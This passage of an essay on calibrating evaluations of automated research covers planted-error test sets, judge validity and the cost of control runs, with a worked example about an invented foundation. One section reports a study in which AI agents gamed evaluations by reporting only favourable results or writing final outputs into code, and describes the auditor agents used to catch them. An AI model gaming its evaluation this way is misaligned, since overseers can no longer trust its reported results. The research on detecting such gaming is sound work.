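*How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) surveys tests of AI systems that review literature, propose ideas, run experiments, write papers or review them. It lists the controls each study used, but the studies were chosen selectively, so it can't show how often such controls are used in general. Many of the controls compare an automatic score with human opinion. Planted cases are also fairly common, though some sets contain only correct or only incorrect cases. One set of 6,350 planted citation errors contains no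 correct citations, so it can't reveal false alarms. A test for a program called Peerispect uses 500 claims that are all supported, so it can't show whether the program catches unsupported ones. On 150 real claims from peer reviews, with four possible verdicts, the program was right at best 28.7% of the time.

Dycke and Gurevych came closer to a full calibration. They made 391 edits that damaged the reasoning in research papers and 540 neutral ones, and ran a positive control. Automatic reviewers did not respond significantly more to the damaging edits than to the neutral ones. Zhang and colleagues add that the result does not explain this failure, since the reviewers may have overlooked the altered passages or read them and missed the fault.

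The survey also warns that checking one kind of judgment does not validate another. If experts agree with a judge about which review is better written, that doesn't show that the judge can tell whether a review's criticisms are true. The same problem applies to judging the foundation's proposals. The benchmark AI Idea Bench estimates whether a research plan is feasible from how often people cite the papers behind its steps, but a much-cited method can still be the wrong one for the experiment. AI Idea Bench reports no comparison with expert opinion on whether the steps would work.

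### Is the calibration worth its cost?

The main obstacle to fully calibrating an evaluation of agents is the number of full runs required. *Automating ML for Science* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents scientific models to improve, and each run used eight H200 graphics processors for 12 hours. A hundred control runs of that size would take 9,600 processor-hours, as much as running four agents once on each of 25 tasks. But most controls don't need the agent. An evaluator can run the scoring software on a prepared model known to be better or no better than the original, and save the full runs for a few checks of the whole process.

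The same study shows the risk of skipping the preparation. In a pilot on 12 tasks with the original research code, agents gamed the evaluation in five, for example by reporting only favourable results or writing the final outputs directly into the code. Zhong and colleagues then reproduced the published result for every task before including it, kept the test data away from the agents, and had other agents look for cheating. These auditors flagged all the known cases from the pilot, and people who checked a sample of clean runs agreed with the auditors' verdicts. These checks make the later finding that no run had cheated more credible.

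Suppose an expert at the invented foundation needs half an hour per planted proposal at $80 an hour, and the judge costs 5 cents per verdict. Each test then costs about $22,400, so the two cost about $45,000. The repair reduced missed gains from 9 in 40 to 1 in 40, a drop of 20 points. If the agent had an even chance of producing a 15-point gain, the calibration lowered the chance of wrongly rejecting it by about 10 points. The calibration therefore paid for itself only if that mistake would have cost more than about $450,000. If the original fault had hidden nearly every gain, the break-even point would have been about $100,000.

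Many decisions are not worth that much, and a small pilot would have caught this fault. Preparing 20 flawed proposals costs $800, and about five of them would have had their flaw in the missing pages. The judge would have accepted nearly all five, and anyone reading its verdicts would have noticed the pattern. A pilot this small can't establish detection rates, so the foundation would still need the full calibration if it wanted to publish the flat result or use it to cancel the agent.
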